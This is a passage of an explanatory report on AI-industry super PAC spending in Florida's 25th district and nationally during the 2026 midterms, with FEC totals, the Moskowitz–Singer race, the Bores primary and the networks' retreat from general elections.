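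FL-25 would add two wins to Think Big's record, one for each election, although the group bought almost all of its advertising before a primary that Moskowitz was winning easily. Defending Our Values would get one win and one loss from a single candidate. Its win is the only one of these results that the AI-funded ads had a realistic chance of deciding, but the total would count it the same as a landslide.

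## The general election and AI money after August

The August primaries set up a general election between Moskowitz, backed by Think Big, and Singer, backed by Defending Our Values. The two super PACs had spent $1.9 million on the primaries, but neither network appears to have spent anything on the general election, which either party could win.

### Spending in FL-25 after the primary

Because reporting deadlines are short, any large general-election purchase should have appeared in FEC records well before December. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a program that collects new filings every six hours. The table compares each committee's total for 1 December with what it had reported before the primary.

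| Committee | Total in FL-25 | Most it could have spent after 18 August |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big | $309,574 for Moskowitz | Less than $10,000 |
| Defending Our Values | $857,426 for Singer, $740,265 against Franzese | $58,939, but probably nothing |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | None | None |
| American Mission | None known | None known |
| Building the Future | None | None |

Think Big had reported all but a small remainder by 11 August, and could have spent that in the last week of the primary.

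Defending Our Values reported $58,939 after 5 August. Any of that spent against Franzese must have come before he lost the primary. The rest was probably primary spending too, because Citation Needed's *Public First* gives the same total for Singer on 22 October as Transformer gives for December. The Public First network had spent nothing on any general-election race until a few days before 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis for The Intercept.

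Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* lists six candidates, none of them in FL-25. Transformer's *Public First* shows that the network's bipartisan super PAC made no independent expenditures of its own. According to Transformer's *Building the Future*, the super PAC of that name, which Leading the Future's allies launched late in the campaign, spent only on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. By Citation Needed's count, the Leading the Future network spent nothing against any Republican, including Singer.

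These totals leave out issue ads by the networks' non-profits, but there are no known examples from FL-25.

Both super PACs could have afforded to keep spending on the race. Think Big had $1.94 million on 14 October, six times what it had spent on Moskowitz, and its parent had far more. Defending Our Values had $632,871 at the end of September, about three quarters of what it had spent supporting Singer.

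The committee's absence is hard to reconcile with its reported aim of preserving the Republican majority, since Republicans could lose the seat only in November. It may have expected the party to pay for the autumn campaign, or concluded that Singer was likely to lose, but it has not publicly explained its decision.

Think Big had a possible reason to stop. Trump endorsed Singer on 1 September, WLRN reported, and Leading the Future wanted Trump's help with a national AI law. Helping Moskowitz against a democratic socialist in August carried little risk of offending the White House, but the risk was much greater in helping him beat Trump's candidate with control of the House at stake.

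### The November campaign

Israel and antisemitism were central to the campaign. Both nominees are Jewish, as are about a quarter of the district's residents. The nominees debated on 20 October at Congregation B'nai Israel in Boca Raton (Gillespie and Bustos, 2026, *Key takeaways from congressional forum*).

Moskowitz's support for Israel was hard to attack, so Singer concentrated on the Democratic Party. Mack (2026) reported in *GOP's Singer 'very prepared' to oust Dem Moskowitz in toss-up Florida race* that Singer criticised his opponent's ties to Democrats and their policy on Israel. In *RJC Proudly Endorses Scott Singer for Congress in FL-25*, the Republican Jewish Coalition conceded that both men were "strong supporters of the U.S.-Israel relationship". It backed Singer mainly because it argued that a Republican House would do more against antisemitism, and added that he was the party's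 only chance that year to gain a Jewish member of Congress.

Some Jewish critics objected that Moskowitz had voted to keep Ilhan Omar, a Minnesota Democrat and critic of Israel, on the Foreign Affairs Committee. Moskowitz answered at the forum that his record was public and that voters could judge it by the antisemites who attacked him, according to a Miami Herald report that The Jerusalem Post carried as *Jewish Democrat Jared Moskowitz wins Florida congressional seat*.

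The campaign's other issues were familiar from other districts. Singer promised low taxes, strong borders and less government waste. In the Republican National Committee's *RNC Statement on FL-25* (2026), national party chairman Joe Gruters accused Moskowitz of blocking a middle-class tax cut and "smearing ICE". Moskowitz's supporters pointed to his work on Florida's gun law.

AI does not seem to have become an issue in the race. Gruters's statement, the Republican Jewish Coalition's endorsement and the Miami Herald's account of the result mention neither AI nor the networks' money. Elsewhere, candidates in both parties were attacking data centres. Sherrod Brown, running for the Senate in Ohio, had spent the most on ads against them, $2.4 million, according to AdImpact's *2026 ad messaging snapshot* (2026). In Wisconsin's race for governor, the Republican Tom Tiffany called his opponent "Data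 center David Crowley".

Nobody in FL-25 campaigned on data centres, possibly because a large one is unlikely to be built in a built-up strip of beach towns. Neither Singer nor Moskowitz could easily criticise the other over the networks' money, because both had benefited from it. One AI super PAC had helped Moskowitz, and another had spent five times as much on Singer's nomination.

### Moskowitz's win

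Moskowitz won by about 51.5% to 46.4% in the early count. Most of the remaining 2% presumably went to Peter Jassenoff, a Libertarian, since the only other candidate on Ballotpedia's list was a write-in.

Trump had carried the same area by 9.2 points in 2024, but Kondik had been right to discount that lead. The margin moved about 14 points towards the Democrats in two years, returning almost exactly to its 2020 level.

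Comparing a congressional election with a presidential one exaggerates Moskowitz's personal achievement, because different people vote in midterms and the national mood had changed. Democrats did well that night in much less promising places, including South Carolina, where Annie Andrews won a Senate seat. Gillespie noted in *Democrat Rep. Jared Moskowitz wins newly created 25th district* (2026) that the new lines had been expected to favour Republicans. Even so, a five-point win for a sitting congressman in an evenly divided district was not surprising in such a year.

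"This district was re-drawn to defeat me," Moskowitz said in his victory statement. "Voters had other plans." He promised to keep confronting antisemitism from the far right and the far left. He does not appear to have said or done anything on AI law since the election, so his position on preemption is as unclear as it was before Think Big supported him. His new term begins on 3 January 2027.

### How The Intercept counted the money

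The networks' absence from FL-25 in the autumn was typical. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

He took the super PACs' independent expenditures from FEC reports and separated primaries from general elections. By 26 October, the groups had spent $8.5 million on general elections, with $7.4 million from Leading the Future and $1.1 million from Public First. He used ratings from the analytics site FiftyPlusOne to decide which races were competitive, and found that 31% of Leading the Future's general-election money, or about $2.3 million, had gone to those races. According to Bot Mutiny, the network was in competitive races only because it was supporting Graham.

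This spending totals $59.2 million. Leading the Future's $2.3 million is just under 4% of that, and some of Public First's money must make up the rest of the 5%.

Sledge also reports that most of the money the networks spent on primaries went to contests whose outcome was in doubt, so the 5% figure does not mean that they avoided close elections. All or nearly all of their money in FL-25 counts as primary spending. This toss-up district therefore adds almost nothing to the 5%, even though the money may have helped to decide who was on the November ballot.

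The count also stopped eight days before the election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, according to Stan, and the timing of its overall spending supports that figure. Sludge's *AI money floods state fights over data centers* (2026) put the network's total at more than $28 million in early September, and it had reached $37.6 million by early December.

Much of the late money went to Graham, whose total rose to $5.2 million. Jobs and Democracy spent another $599,445 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican in a swing seat. If only those two races count as contested, the share of spending that went to contested races rises to about 9% of the $64 million the networks had spent by December, which is nearly double the published figure but still small.

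Campaign Legal Center has filed an FEC complaint about hidden vendors. Bot Mutiny reports that Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants and American Mission had paid $17.4 million to a similar company, Summit Ridge Media Group. Those payments may conceal who made the ads, but the filings still show which candidate each expenditure was for, so the complaint does not undermine the count. Leading the Future says its methods are legal, and the FEC has too few members to rule on the complaint.

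### The fight over Alex Bores

The networks spent 42% of their primary money on one House primary, in which Alex Bores was a candidate. Bores, a New York state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety and reporting duties on AI developers. Sledge counted $21.3 million spent for or against him, and Transformer's later figures add up to about $23.2 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded New York legislators to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future then supported the version New York adopted. CNBC reported that the network still spent millions to defeat Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

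Leading the Future's attack on Bores was a mixed success as a Fairshake-style warning to other politicians. Bores lost, but the winner also supported AI safety rules. The attack prompted the rival network to spend nearly two dollars for every dollar Leading the Future spent. It also drew a great deal of attention to Bores and to AI. He told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

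Sledge suggests that this one primary may have pushed the industry out of public view. Leading the Future's spending is consistent with that, since it spent almost nothing against any candidate other than Bores. But Bores had been its only major target from the start, so this does not prove that it changed its plans. It may never have intended to attack more than one or two people.

### Why the networks held back in November

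Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that AI companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and AI systems that threaten people's jobs. On election night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Andrews had called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". Graham lost despite the network's largest general-election investment.

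A Data for Progress poll suggests that the AI industry's support could hurt a candidate. About three quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support someone they knew an AI super PAC had backed. But Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, sponsored the poll, and people often overstate how much a single fact would change their vote. Koltai also found that the networks' ads often don't mention AI, so voters may not know about the backing. A well-funded opponent in a close race can tell them who paid, which makes the industry's help riskier there than in a safe seat.

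Public hostility explains Leading the Future's caution better than it explains Public First's. Public First wants stricter regulation, so it should have gained from the public's mood, but it spent even less on the general election. A more likely reason is that it was short of usable money. Its three super PACs had a combined total of less than $1.8 million at the end of September, after spending most of their money on Bores, and Anthropic's $40 million was not available for elections. Public First Action could have sent more, but nobody outside the group knows how much unrestricted money it had left.

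Leading the Future had no such shortage of money. Its network reported $34 million in cash shortly before the election and finished with just over $20 million unspent. However, Greg Brockman and his wife withdrew from a planned second gift of $25 million, and he said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). A Public First spokesman, who had an obvious interest in saying so, told The Intercept that the network's "biggest backers are walking away."

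Safe seats were probably attractive in themselves. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge says the aim may be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress" who can stop regulation. A likely winner is a better prospect for that than a candidate with even odds, and helping one does not anger the other party's leaders. But Leading the Future also wants preemption, which requires a majority, so it has good reason to maintain good relations with both parties.

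Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions about its spending. Its allies' spending suggests a change of method more than a retreat. On 31 August Build American AI, the network's non-profit, announced a campaign in defence of data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It had about $50 million in cash, roughly five times what the network's super PACs later spent on the general election. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group would pay for advertising, research and local organising, and expand as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027.

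That was a reasonable response if the main problem was public opinion, since another ad praising a congressman's record would not make data centres more popular. Florida was not one of the three states in the first round.
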